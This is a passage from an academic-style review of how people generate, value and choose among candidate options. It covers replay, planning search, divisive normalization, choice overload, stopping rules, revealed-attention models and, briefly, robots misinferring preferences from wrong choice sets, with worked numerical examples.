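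The question is difficult to settle from the content of replay alone because different theories can predict the same sequences. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) presents a model in which memories reactivate one another through the contexts they share. The model reproduces existing findings without assuming that replay optimises behaviour. Under this model, other parts of the brain could still use the reactivated memories to make a decision, even if the brain did not select them for that purpose.

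Disrupting replay gives more direct evidence about what it does. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany replay in awake rats. The rats became worse at a task in which they had to remember where they had just been to decide where to go. The bursts therefore matter for behaviour, but because the task depends on both memory and choice, this result doesn't establish which of the two they support.

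A stronger test would check whether replaying the left arm changes its value signal in the striatum, and whether that change affects the rat's next choice. Blocking only the replay sequences for the left arm should then prevent both effects. If blocking them doesn't alter the next choice but the rat later forgets what was in the left arm, memory maintenance would be the better explanation.

### How people search through a plan

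A person's choices are only indirect evidence of which branches they considered. In 2022, Frederick Callaway and colleagues hid the payoffs in a planning problem and had participants uncover them with a computer mouse. The order in which participants uncovered the payoffs showed which branches they were exploring.

The researchers compared this order with an optimal model's, which weighs the benefit of each step of planning against the effort it takes. Suppose the visitor thinks that a morning at the museum is worth 6 units and a morning at the market is worth 5. More thought would show that the market is worth either 2 or 8, with equal probability. If she chooses now, she gets 6 from the museum. If she thinks about the market first, she gets 8 from the market half the time and 6 from the museum the other half, or 7 on average. So thinking about the market is worth 1 unit, minus the effort.

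If the market could be worth only 1 or 3, thinking about it would not help the visitor, because she would choose the museum either way. Gain follows the same logic, since evaluation is useful only when it might change behaviour. The visitor also needs a rough idea of what she might discover, though not a full valuation.

People's searches broadly resembled those of the optimal model. No simple rule matched them as closely, including best-first search, which always continues the branch that looks best so far. That rule works well in some problems and badly in others, and people adapted their searches to the problem. They also departed from the optimal model in consistent ways, so they may have limits that the model leaves out. The review *Naturalistic reinforcement learning* (2024) interprets results like these as a sign that human planning has developed to make efficient use of limited resources.

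Using a mouse may change how people plan. Uncovering a payoff takes longer than having a thought, and the screen shows every branch from the start, so participants do not have to come up with options themselves.

People can also shorten a search by dividing the problem into parts. In 2015, Huys and colleagues reported that people facing a task like the one with boxes set themselves subgoals and planned shorter sequences to reach them. If the visitor plans each half of her ten hours separately, she has 243 sequences to consider for each half, or 486 instead of 59,049. But she may miss a good plan in which the morning and afternoon depend on each other. People in the experiment chose subgoals that saved nearly as much work as possible, but they still pruned at large losses.

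*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) studied how far ahead people plan, using problems that required planning for one to eight subgoals. Participants tended to plan only as far as each problem demanded. This helps with long plans, because each extra step multiplies the number of branches.

Board games let researchers study much larger trees. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, gives about 810,000 sequences. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) notes that expert players probably examine far fewer positions than computer programs do.

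In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied people playing a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. Their model uses features such as three pieces in a line to quickly estimate how good each position is. It then explores the most promising moves further and drops those that look much worse than the best. Estimates from the model suggest that players searched more deeply as they gained experience. A quick estimate takes much less work than a full evaluation, but it can miss a move whose advantage appears only several turns later.

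In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar describe an artificial network that can either act or pause to simulate a sequence of actions, and that learns when pausing is worth the time. It draws the simulated actions from its current tendencies, so it is most likely to simulate the actions it is most likely to take. Its pauses vary much as people's thinking times do, and its simulated routes resemble replay in rodents.

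This resembles Morris and colleagues' proposal that cached values bring candidates to mind, but applies it to whole plans instead of single actions. A visitor who usually goes to museums would imagine days that begin at a museum and give little thought to days that begin at the market, even if some of those were better.

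## How many candidates are valued and when the search stops

A visitor who has thought of a museum, a market and a boat trip still has to compare them. Her brain might value all three at once or one after another. If it values them at once, each new candidate competes with the others for a limited range of firing rates. Valuing them in turn takes longer with each new candidate, and she has to remember how good the earlier ones seemed.

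### All candidates at once

Divisive normalization is a neural computation that divides the signal for one option by the summed signals for all the options present. In a simple form,

R_i = K × V_i / (σ + Σ V_j)

where R_i is the firing rate that stands for option i, V_i is the option's value, K sets the scale, and Σ V_j adds up the values of all the options, including i. The constant σ keeps the signal for a single option of very low value from jumping to the maximum.

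Suppose K is 100 and σ is 10. Two options worth 40 and 30 give signals of 100 × 40 / 80 = 50 and 100 × 30 / 80 = 37.5. Adding six options worth 20 each raises the denominator from 80 to 200, so the first two signals fall to 20 and 15. The last row of the table assumes that each signal also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5.

| | Two options | Eight options |
|---|---|---|
| Signal for the best option | 50 | 20 |
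| Signal for the second-best option | 37.5 | 15 |
| Difference | 12.5 | 5 |
| Chance that noise puts the second-best ahead of the best | 4% | 24% |

The best signal is always a third larger than the second-best, so without noise the best option would always win. Errors increase because the signals shrink and the noise does not. In *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences*, Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2013) predicted more generally that people choose more randomly, and miss the best option more often, as the set grows.

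In *Efficiently irrational*, Glimcher (2022) argues that the brain makes more errors when it has more options because it uses its limited resources efficiently. The brain uses about 400 of the 2,000 kilocalories a person eats each day. If ten times the precision took ten times the energy, that person would need another 3,600 kilocalories a day. Neurons also have a maximum firing rate, so they should devote most of their range to the values they are likely to encounter, and normalization does roughly that. Neurons in the visual system use the same computation to encode brightness.

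In Glimcher's fuller version of the formula, the constant changes with the values the chooser has seen recently. He describes an experiment in which hungry people bid repeatedly on only their ten favourite or ten least favourite snacks out of 30. When they then saw all 30, people who had been bidding on their favourites bid too little, and people who had been bidding on their least favourites bid too much. The bias faded over about 45 trials. So a candidate's value may depend on what the person was considering a few minutes earlier, as well as on the other current candidates.

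Some of the neural evidence comes from the lateral intraparietal area, where Platt and Glimcher had looked for signals of the value of eye movements. In 2011, Kenway Louie and colleagues found that neurons there fired less for a target with a fixed reward when the other targets on the screen offered larger rewards.

### Tests with a third option

Normalization predicts that a third option can affect a person's choice between the other two, which standard theories of rational choice rule out. Under those theories, offering rosé should not make someone who prefers red wine to white switch to white. With normalization, a better third option shrinks the signals for the first two and makes them easier to confuse.

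Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013), in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, reported this effect in monkeys choosing between amounts of juice and in people choosing between snacks. Both monkeys and people chose the better of two options less reliably as the value of the third increased.

Sebastian Gluth and colleagues repeated the human experiment in 2020 with more than 100 people and found no such effect. Summerfield and Dumbalska's *How does value distract?* calls this failure to replicate convincing. Gluth and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, used the original code and found the same null result in data from another laboratory. They also identified a weakness in one of the original analyses that could have produced a false positive.

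Gluth and colleagues did find that people took longer to choose when the third option was more valuable. A second experiment, with 37 people, tracked eye movements. Good and bad third options both attracted attention at first, but people soon stopped looking at the bad ones. Gluth and colleagues therefore attribute the third option's influence to attention, not normalization. Summerfield and Dumbalska point out that this explanation does not fit the monkeys, which responded about ten times faster than people and showed an even larger effect.

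*Divisive normalization does influence decisions with multiple alternatives* (Webb, Glimcher and Louie, 2020) is the original researchers' reply. The formula predicts only a small effect with three options, which is a difficulty for both sides. In the example above, raising the value of a third option from 5 to 25 increases the chance of confusing the first two from about 5% to 9%. Six extra options would provide a much stronger test than one.

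A valuable third option may also improve choices. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* reports both harmful and helpful effects in data from three sites. One explanation for the helpful effect is that a more valuable third option increases inhibition among all the options, which slows the competition and gives the best option more time to win. If both effects occur, they could cancel out in an average over all trials, so a null result would not show that normalization is absent. But a theory that combines opposite effects is harder to refute.

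*Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* gives more direct evidence, since magnetic stimulation over part of the parietal cortex weakened the harmful effect of distractors. This suggests that normalization, if it is the cause, happens at least partly where the brain compares options for action.

Evidence for normalization is mixed in the regions most closely associated with value. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* found normalized signals in monkeys, and these changed depending on whether the monkeys had a choice. But *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making* (Wu and Glimcher, 2018) describes the response to an option in these areas as independent of the alternatives. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* calls the evidence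 for divisive normalization in these areas scant, and found that divisive normalization poorly explained how people represent the values they learn from rewards.

Normalization in the parietal cortex is therefore fairly well supported, but its influence on what people choose is uncertain. None of these experiments measured what happens when a person adds candidates from memory. If a vague idea of a boat trip produces a weaker signal than a boat in view, the idea would interfere less with the other candidates.

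### One option at a time

In 2018, Benjamin Hayden and Rubén Moreno-Bote argued that the brain values only the option a person is attending to. In their account, she accepts or rejects that option, and if she rejects it, her attention moves to another, though she can return to the first one later. Hayden and Moreno-Bote drew partly on theories of foraging, in which an animal usually meets one possible meal at a time and has to decide whether to take it or keep looking.

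Their main objection to parallel valuation is the wiring it would require. If each option has its own group of value neurons, a shopper facing dozens of cereals needs dozens of groups, all connected so that they can compete, and a new cereal would need a new group. A single group that encodes the value of whatever has the shopper's attention avoids this problem, provided the rest of the brain keeps track of which option that is. This matters for option generation because an idea that has just come to mind could not already have its own value neurons.

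The neurons still need some way to compare the present option with an earlier one. Hayden and Moreno-Bote suggest that the first option leaves them less responsive, so that

response to the second option = α × V₂ / (1 + β × V₁)

where V₁ and V₂ are the two values, α sets how strongly the neuron responds and β sets how much the first option suppresses it. If α is 1 and β is 0.01, an option worth 30 gives a response of 27 after an option worth 10, but only 21 after an option worth 40. The formula is another form of divisive normalization, but it works over time.

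Hayden and Moreno-Bote propose that when there are three or more options, the brain compares each new one with only the best so far. If so, six mediocre options would add nothing to the divisor, however long they took to consider, whereas under normalization over the whole set they would increase it. Experimenters could test this by adding many poor options and checking whether the neural signals for the good ones shrink, as they should under normalization. Hayden and Moreno-Bote acknowledged that they had no recordings of single neurons during choices with more than two options.

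In 2016, Erin Rich and Joni Wallis provided some of the best evidence that the brain values options in turn. They recorded from many orbitofrontal neurons at once in monkeys that had learned how much reward each of several pictures predicted. They used trials with a single picture to identify the pattern of activity for each value. When two pictures appeared together, the activity switched back and forth between the two patterns. The switches did not follow the monkey's gaze, so they probably reflected shifts in its attention. Monkeys also chose faster when the pattern for the option they went on to choose was present more of the time.

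Azab and Hayden (2017), in *Correlates of decisional dynamics in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, recorded 129 neurons in two monkeys that saw one gamble and then another before choosing. The gambles' values varied randomly from trial to trial, so slow drift in firing is unlikely to explain the results. While the first gamble was on the screen, 27% of the neurons encoded its value. While the second was on the screen, 16% encoded its value and 23% still encoded the first's.

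The neurons most sensitive to one gamble's value tended to be the most sensitive to the other's, as expected if a single group of neurons evaluated both. The monkeys also seemed to start deciding before the second gamble appeared. By then, the pattern of activity for the first gamble already differed slightly depending on whether the monkey would later choose it.

These recordings do not show that the brain can hold only one value at a time, since some neurons continued to encode the first gamble after the second replaced it. Hayden and Moreno-Bote can explain this as neurons encoding the second gamble's value relative to the first. The experimenters also showed the gambles one at a time, which made the monkeys attend to them in turn. The earlier work that found no offer values in this region showed the juice options together, and this difference may explain the conflicting results.

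Other researchers still argue that separate groups of neurons represent different goods. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) builds its model on orbitofrontal neurons that each encode a particular good in the same way, whatever the alternative. *Economic choices under simultaneous or sequential offers* found that the same groups of orbitofrontal neurons take part whether two juices appear together or one after the other. When a monkey has tasted two juices thousands of times, its brain has had plenty of practice assigning neurons to each, but this arrangement would be harder to extend to the many products on a supermarket shelf.

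Valuing options in turn has its own drawbacks. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, monkeys chose between juices less accurately when the juices appeared one after the other than when they appeared together, and they favoured the second juice in the sequence. *Order matters* (Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione, 2020) tested the idea that people silently compare each new option with the best so far, after which the winner seems a little better and the loser a little worse. The results favoured this idea over the usual assumption that people gather all the values before comparing them. An early candidate that wins several comparisons could therefore end up seeming better than it is.

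Parallel valuation is most plausible when a few familiar options are in view. A person mostly recalls candidates from memory one at a time, so she largely has to start valuing them in sequence. In that case the neural code sets no maximum number of candidates, and how many she considers depends on when she stops. For example, she can consider ten restaurants in an evening while remembering only the best one.

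### More options on offer

If considering options takes time and effort, a large selection could leave people worse off. In 2000, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper described a tasting table in a grocery shop that displayed either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped at it bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Psychologists call this kind of result choice overload.

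Choice overload has not proved to be a general rule. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero. The results varied widely, with some experiments finding overload and others finding that people were happier with more options. In 2015, Alexander Chernev and colleagues analysed a similar set of studies and concluded that overload is more likely when the options are complex, the task is difficult or people do not know what they like.

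An average overload effect of zero makes sense if people usually ignore most of the selection. *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* summarizes older research in which people quickly narrowed many alternatives down to between two and five. A shopper who always buys raspberry or apricot jam is unaffected when the shop adds 18 other flavours. A shopper with no favourites has no quick way to rule any out, and Chernev and colleagues found overload in people without such preferences.

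People do not narrow every set of options. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) found that people considered all the options when there were only three.

In 2018, Elena Reutskaja and colleagues looked for signs of choice overload in brain activity. Participants in a scanner chose a landscape photograph to have printed on an item such as a mug, from sets of 6, 12 or 24. Activity in the striatum and the anterior cingulate cortex was highest for sets of 12. Participants also described 12 as about the right number, 6 as too few and 24 as too many. When they only browsed the pictures without having to choose, the peak at 12 disappeared.

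Reutskaja and colleagues interpret the activity as the benefit of a larger set minus the effort of choosing from it. The benefit grows more and more slowly while the effort keeps growing, so the difference rises and then falls. The result fits that account well. But 12 is the number of pictures on offer, not the number people seriously considered. The experiment also compared only three sizes, so the real peak could lie anywhere between 6 and 24. The peak would probably differ for jobs or apartments.

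### When another candidate is worth the effort

A simple model shows how the benefit of one more candidate shrinks. Suppose that option values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a person picks the best of the n options she evaluates. On average the best is worth

n / (n + 1)

and the nth option has added 1 / (n(n + 1)) to it. She should therefore keep adding options as long as this gain is greater than the cost of considering one more. The table assumes a cost of 0.03 per option.

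| Options considered | Average value of the best | Gain from the last option | Average value minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.470 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.660 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.680 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.683 |
| 6 | 0.857 | 0.024 | 0.677 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 0.609 |

She should stop at five, because the fifth option adds slightly more than it costs and the sixth adds less. Four or six would be almost as good. The best number is also not very sensitive to the cost. She should consider two options if each costs 0.1, and nine if each costs 0.01. The list stays short despite this tenfold difference, which may partly explain why researchers find small consideration sets in so many different situations.

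In this calculation, she fixes the number of options in advance, as in the price searches that George Stigler analysed in 1961. She does better if she can decide after each option whether to go on. If the best so far is worth x, one more option improves on it by (1 − x)² / 2 on average. Since the effort of considering each option subtracts 0.03, she should go on only while x is below about 0.755, and take the first option worth at least that much. On average, she will consider about four options and end up with 0.755 after subtracting the effort, compared with 0.683 for the fixed list of five.

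The second rule is a form of Simon's satisficing in which a calculation determines what counts as good enough. It also fits Nelle and Cushman's finding that people in the months task were more likely to stop after thinking of a good answer.

People whose best ideas tend to come first should stop sooner. Suppose someone's best option so far is worth 0.7, and she should keep looking only if the next option would add more than 0.03 on average. If the next option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, it would add 0.045 on average, so she should continue. If later ideas are worse and range only from 0 to 0.9, it would add just 0.022, so she should stop. The handball players with good first options therefore have a reason to name only two or three. A person with poor first ideas needs to search longer, provided she can recognize a better one.

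Hauser and Wernerfelt's 1990 model of shoppers uses the same balance of gain and cost. A shopper adds a product to her consideration set if she expects it to improve her best choice by more than the cost of evaluating it. The improvement depends on both the product's quality and what is already in the set.

Suppose a cook's usual pasta is worth 8 to her on half of all evenings and 4 on the others, depending on her mood, and she could also consider a second dish with the same values and odds. Another pasta that appeals to her on the same evenings adds nothing. If the second dish appeals to her independently of the first, at least one of the two is worth 8 on three evenings out of four, and her average rises from 6 to 7. If the effort of considering a second dish takes away 0.5, she should consider the independent dish but not the other pasta. A good consideration set is therefore not always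 a list of the individually best options. Memory may make such a set harder to assemble, because one idea tends to lead to another like it.

### Many options briefly or a few in depth

So far we have assumed that one look is enough to learn an option's value. Usually people can learn more about an option by thinking longer, so they have to divide their effort between considering more options and considering each one more carefully. Moreno-Bote and colleagues, who analysed this problem in 2020, call it the breadth–depth dilemma.

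*Balance between breadth and depth in human many-alternative decisions* (2022) gives the example of someone who moves to a new area and has to find an online food supplier. Suppose she can afford 100 trial orders and has to decide in advance how to divide them among suppliers. Each supplier has its own probability of sending good food, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. If k of the n orders from a supplier are good, her best estimate of that probability is (k + 1) / (n + 2). She then picks the supplier with the highest estimate.

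| Suppliers tried | Orders from each | Average chance that the chosen supplier's next order is good |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 67% |
| 50 | 2 | 75% |
| 20 | 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 10 | 87% |
| 5 | 20 | 82% |
| 2 | 50 | 66% |

Of these options, trying ten suppliers works best. If she tries every supplier once, about half of them send a good order and she can't tell which of those is best, while trying only two teaches her a lot about suppliers that may both be mediocre. With a budget of four orders, she does better trying four suppliers once each (65%) than two suppliers twice each (61%).

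Moreno-Bote and colleagues found the same pattern more generally. When up to roughly ten samples are available, the best plan is to sample as many options as possible once each. With more samples, it is better to concentrate on a few options, and the best number of options grows only with about the square root of the number of samples. Even a person who could sample every option should therefore ignore most of them.

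The number of options worth examining also depends on how good they are. *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* explains that when most options are good, it is better to examine a few closely to find the best, but when most are bad, it is better to try many for a chance of finding a satisfactory one.

People come close to these solutions. In the 2022 study, participants divided a budget among imaginary suppliers of apricots. They tried as many suppliers as they could when the budget was small and concentrated on a few when it was large. But the number they tried grew faster than the square root of the budget. With ten times the budget, they tried between five and six times as many suppliers, while the square-root rule gives about three times as many. Part of this difference may come from the small budgets in the experiment,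 for which trying everything once is correct. Participants also divided their orders too evenly among the suppliers they picked, although this made their results only slightly worse.

*Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (2022) analyses plans with several steps, such as choosing a country for a holiday, then a city, then a restaurant. When capacity is limited, it is usually best to follow a few possibilities far ahead. Considering many countries briefly is better only when capacity is low and most possibilities are poor, and even then the advantage is slight.

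All of these models assume that sampling a new option takes no more effort than sampling a familiar one. But a person who has to think of the options herself also spends effort finding each one, and finding them usually gets harder as the obvious ones run out. This should lead her to sample even fewer options, each more thoroughly, so the models probably overstate how many candidates she should generate.

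### Proposals that need no prior decision

Each of these rules requires information before the search begins. To decide whether a sixth dish is worth thinking of, a cook needs some idea of how good it might be and how much effort it would take to think of. Working that out also takes effort, so she would first have to decide whether it was worth working out, and that decision would take effort too. In 1996, the economist John Conlisk described this regress as a basic difficulty for theories that add the effort of thinking to an otherwise rational choice.

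The usual reply is that the regress ends in a process that requires no decision. On this view, the time of day and the sight of the kitchen automatically bring pasta to the cook's mind because of what she has learned, and she starts evaluating from there.

For this to work, the first step must not go through a list of every possible action. As in Morris and colleagues' simulation, even quick look-ups of stored values would add up. At a thousandth of a second each, a million look-ups would take nearly 17 minutes.

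Memory can avoid going through the list because a cue activates many linked items at once without activating the rest. In 1974, however, John Anderson found that people recognized a fact about a person or place more slowly when they had learned more facts about that person or place. The delay was only a fraction of a second, and it depended on how many facts shared the cue, not on how much they knew overall. If option generation works the same way, a cook who knows 500 recipes should think of her first dish almost as fast as one who knows 50. If she takes close to ten times as long, she is probably searching a list, and the reply fails.

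A quick valuation also seems to come before careful thought when options are in view. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (2018) found that people were more likely to look first at higher-value options. This was true even after accounting for which option each person eventually chose, so it was not just a sign that they had already decided. Some information about value had guided their attention before they examined any option closely. But the options were shown on a screen, and getting information about value that way is easier than finding an option in memory.

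Learned proposals also cannot explain the first time a person tries an action, because the person has no earlier results to learn from. The earliest candidates must come from instinct, objects within reach, other people's example and accident. An infant who has stored no values still grasps and kicks, and learns from the results. The regress therefore ends partly in learning and partly in sources that involve no valuation by the person.

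These sources often produce different proposals. The cook may think of pasta out of habit, toast because there is bread on the counter, and lentils because a guest is vegetarian. If she had to work out which source to trust, the regress would start again. She avoids this if the proposals compete and the strongest one gets her attention first, much as movements compete in the affordance competition hypothesis. The strength of each source can come from experience.

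Likewise, a person can behave as if she had a stopping threshold of 0.755 without calculating it. She can learn to keep looking in situations where she has often settled too soon and regretted it, and to stop earlier where more thought seldom changes her mind. Jensen and colleagues built an artificial network that learned in this way to pause and plan when doing so was worth the time.

The reply therefore explains how a search can begin and end without an endless series of calculations. The evidence that people's proposals come from learned value is weaker, since the months experiments found only a small effect. Learned value also doesn't guarantee good proposals. A cook who never thinks of lentil soup never finds out how much her guests would enjoy it, so its stored value stays low and she keeps overlooking it. Experience corrects her mistakes about the dishes she makes much more easily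 than those about the dishes she leaves out.

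## Inferring preferences when the considered options are unknown

When a person chooses one option over another, we can infer that she prefers it only if she considered both, as Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out in *Revealed Attention*. The standard rule in economics, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, requires only that both were available. Someone who reads just the first page of search results may miss the result she would have liked best. Similarly, a cook who goes a year without making lentil soup may dislike it, or she may never have thought of it.

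More observations do not remove the difficulty. On any evening, the cook may have considered only the dish she made, so her choices are compatible with any preference. To learn anything about her preferences, the observer has to assume something about how options get into the consideration set.

### A model of noticing and choosing

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, assume that a person notices each available option with a fixed probability and chooses the best one she notices. The probability that she chooses option a from choice set A is then

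P(a, A) = γ(a) × Π (1 − γ(b))

where γ(a) is the probability that she notices a, and Π multiplies over all the options b in A that she likes better than a. In other words, she chooses a if she notices it and notices nothing better. If she notices nothing at all, she falls back on a default, such as leaving the shop empty-handed.

Suppose the cook prefers risotto to pasta, but risotto comes to mind on 30% of evenings and pasta on 90%. She makes risotto whenever she thinks of it, so on 30% of evenings. She makes pasta when she thinks of it but not of risotto, which happens on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of evenings. On the remaining 7%, she thinks of neither and orders a takeaway.

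Now suppose that a computer program tries to learn her preferences from these dinners. Like many such programs, it assumes that she weighs every option and chooses each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(a) = e^u(a) / Σ e^u(b)

The difference in utility between two dishes is then the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. For pasta and risotto, that is ln(63 / 30) = ln 2.1, or about 0.74 in favour of pasta. She actually prefers risotto, and data from more dinners will only increase the program's confidence in the wrong answer.

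The error can also occur when attention is less lopsided than this. If risotto comes to mind on 30% of evenings, she makes pasta more often than risotto when pasta comes to mind on more than 0.3 / 0.7 = 43% of evenings. But if she thought of risotto on at least half of evenings, she would never make pasta more often than risotto, because she makes risotto, her favourite, every time she thinks of it.

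### What changing the options reveals

The observer can discover the mistake by watching what the cook does when one of the dishes is unavailable. The table compares what she does with what the program predicts.

| Ingredients in the house | What she does | What the program predicts |
|---|---|---|
| For both dishes | Risotto 30%, pasta 63%, takeaway 7% | Risotto 30%, pasta 63%, takeaway 7% |
| For risotto only | Risotto 30%, takeaway 70% | Risotto 81%, takeaway 19% |
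| For pasta only | Pasta 90%, takeaway 10% | Pasta 90%, takeaway 10% |

When the rice runs out, pasta rises from 63% to 90%, exactly as the program predicts, so this observation would not expose the error. The error shows up when the pasta runs out, because the program predicts that she will make risotto on most of the evenings when she would have made pasta. Risotto actually stays at 30%, since she was already making it every time she thought of it.

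In an earlier version of the paper, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) turn this into a general rule. If removing one option doesn't change how often a person chooses another, she prefers the option that remains. If she chooses the remaining option more often, she prefers the one that was removed. Given choice frequencies from enough different choice sets, an observer can work out her complete ranking and how often she notices each option.

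The observer can even estimate attention before knowing the ranking. Suppose curry comes to mind on half of all evenings. The cook orders a takeaway 7% of the time when she could make risotto or pasta, 35% when she could make risotto or curry, and 5% when she could make pasta or curry. Then

γ(risotto) = 1 − √(0.07 × 0.35 / 0.05) = 1 − √0.49 = 0.3

The formula works because she orders a takeaway only when both dishes fail to come to mind, and the model treats these failures as independent.

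These results depend heavily on the assumption that the chance of noticing an option stays the same when other options are added or removed. A cook who has run out of pasta might think harder about what else to make. If risotto then came to mind on 50% of evenings instead of 30%, the rule would wrongly imply that she prefers pasta. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if attention can vary freely with the set of available options, any preference ranking is consistent with any choice frequencies.

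What an observer can infer also depends on the default. Suppose the cook can't order a takeaway and keeps thinking until one of the two dishes comes to mind. She then makes risotto 32% of the time and pasta 68%. Someone who preferred pasta, and thought of pasta 51% of the time and risotto 50%, would produce the same figures. Removing one of the dishes would not help the observer, because both people would always make the remaining dish.

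Even when the model fits perfectly, its probabilities have a second interpretation. The cook might think of both dishes every evening but be in the mood for risotto on only 30% of evenings and for pasta on 90%. Her choices would be identical. Manzini and Mariotti suggest telling the two interpretations apart by looking at how people react to mistakes, such as a waiter bringing the wrong dish. The cook would be pleased to get risotto instead of pasta if she had overlooked it, but disappointed if she wasn't in the mood for it. The difference matters because suggesting risotto would help her only if she had overlooked it.

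### Learning from reversals

Masatlioglu and colleagues need no probabilities and make a weaker assumption. They assume only that removing an option a person had not considered leaves her consideration set unchanged, and they call a pattern of attention with this property an attention filter. Looking only at the three cheapest suppliers is an attention filter, because the three cheapest stay the same when a more expensive supplier closes.

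Suppose a diner chooses curry from a menu of curry, pasta and soup. When the pasta runs out, she switches to soup. If she had not considered pasta, its absence would have changed nothing, so she must have considered it. Since she still chose curry when pasta was available, she prefers curry to pasta.

Her view of soup is harder to establish. Suppose she also chooses curry over pasta when there is no soup, and pasta over soup when there is no curry. Two explanations fit all four choices:

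| Her ranking | What she overlooks |
|---|---|
| Soup, curry, pasta | Soup, whenever pasta is on the menu |
| Curry, pasta, soup | Curry, when the only other dish is soup |

Both put curry above pasta, so the observer can be sure only of that preference. Repeated observations could reveal the rest of her ranking if Manzini and Mariotti's stronger assumptions hold. Removing soup from the menu would make her choose curry more often if she prefers soup to curry, but would make no difference if she prefers curry.

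An attention filter can reveal a preference that seems to contradict the choices. In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a supermarket sells four products, A, B, C and D, listed from a shopper's most to least preferred. She looks only in the first aisle, which has room for two products. The shop puts C and D there whenever it has them. B and D come in boxes too large to share an aisle, and A goes in the first aisle only if there is space left.

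With everything in stock, she finds C and D and buys C. When D sells out, she finds B and C and buys B. When C also sells out, she finds A and B and buys A. Removing D changed her choice from C to B, so she had considered D and preferred C. Removing C then changed her choice from B to A, so she had considered C and preferred B. She therefore prefers B to D. A criterion that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed would instead rank D above B, because she never buys B while D is in stock and buys D if the shop has only those two.

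The method can infer preferences only from reversals like these. If a person's choices are perfectly consistent, she may have considered everything and picked her favourite, or she may have noticed only what she chose. The attention filter assumption may also fail. A shopper may overlook a product on a crowded shelf but notice it once a few others are gone, including some she never looked at.

### Evidence from purchases

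In 2010, Erjen van Nierop and colleagues estimated consideration sets from records of what households bought. Their model has one part for whether a household considers a brand and another for which of the considered brands it buys. They first tested the method in an online experiment with a simulated supermarket shelf, where shoppers also reported which brands they had considered. They concluded that the method could recover the sets from choices alone. Manzini and Mariotti report that, in the household data, the random influences on whether a household considered one brand were unrelated to those for other brands, which supports Manzini and Mariotti's assumption that people notice options independently.

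Brands on a shelf may be a favourable case, because a shopper can see them all. When people search their memories, one idea tends to lead to another. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) models a person who starts with a few options and adds others that she associates with the best ones so far. A cook who starts with pasta and curry might think of lasagne if she prefers pasta, or dal if she prefers curry. The options she thinks of therefore depend on her preferences, which can produce patterns of choice that models cannot explain if they keep attention separate from preference.

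An observer does not always need to separate people's preferences from the options they considered. In *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove that demand at different prices and incomes is enough to determine how much money would compensate people for a price rise, provided that people consider the same options before and after the rise.

Suppose a bus fare rises from £2 to £3, and that 60% of commuters take the bus at £2, 45% at £2.50 and 40% just below £3. If we ignore the effect of compensation on people's spending, anyone who would give up the bus at £2.50 loses at most 50p from the rise, because she has an alternative nearly as good. The 40% who didn't take the bus at £2 lose nothing, 15% lose up to 50p, 5% lose between 50p and £1, and the 40% who stay on the bus lose the full £1. A commuter who stays loses £1 whether she hates the tram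 or has never heard of it.

Bhattacharya and Martin also show why an observer cannot tell these two commuters apart from their choices. Under the paper's assumptions, the observer can always treat an overlooked option as one that the person considers but values very little, without changing any choice or loss. A subsidy would distinguish the commuters if it were large enough that everyone who knew about the tram would take it, because anyone still on the bus must have overlooked the tram.

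A transport authority can therefore set fares without knowing which options commuters consider. But someone recommending the tram needs to know this, because the recommendation helps only commuters who had overlooked the tram.

### When a robot assumes the wrong options

Reward inference means using a person's actions to estimate what she wants, by fitting a model of how her preferences produce her choices. Researchers usually call it inverse reinforcement learning when the data are sequences of actions. The model has to include the options she was choosing among, and a robot inferring her preferences usually has to guess those options.

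*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot infers a person's preferences from her choice but is wrong about which options she chose from. The paper calls these options the "choice set", which is the consideration set when she overlooks some of what is available. In one example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared both packs concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

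The robot updates its beliefs with the formula

P(θ | c) ∝ P(θ) × e^(β r_θ(c)) / Σ e^(β r_θ(c′))

where θ is a hypothesis about what she wants, r_θ(c) is how good her choice c would be if θ were true, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. The sum covers every option c′ that the robot believes she considered.

Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Either the shopper likes value for money and the cheap pack is worth 1 unit more to her, or she likes flashy packaging and the expensive pack is worth 1 unit more. With β equal to 1, one purchase of the expensive pack raises the probability that she likes flashy packaging from 50% to 73%, and five purchases raise it to over 99%. If the robot knew that she had noticed only the expensive pack, the fraction in the formula would equal 1 under both hypotheses, and its belief would stay at 50% however often she bought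 it.

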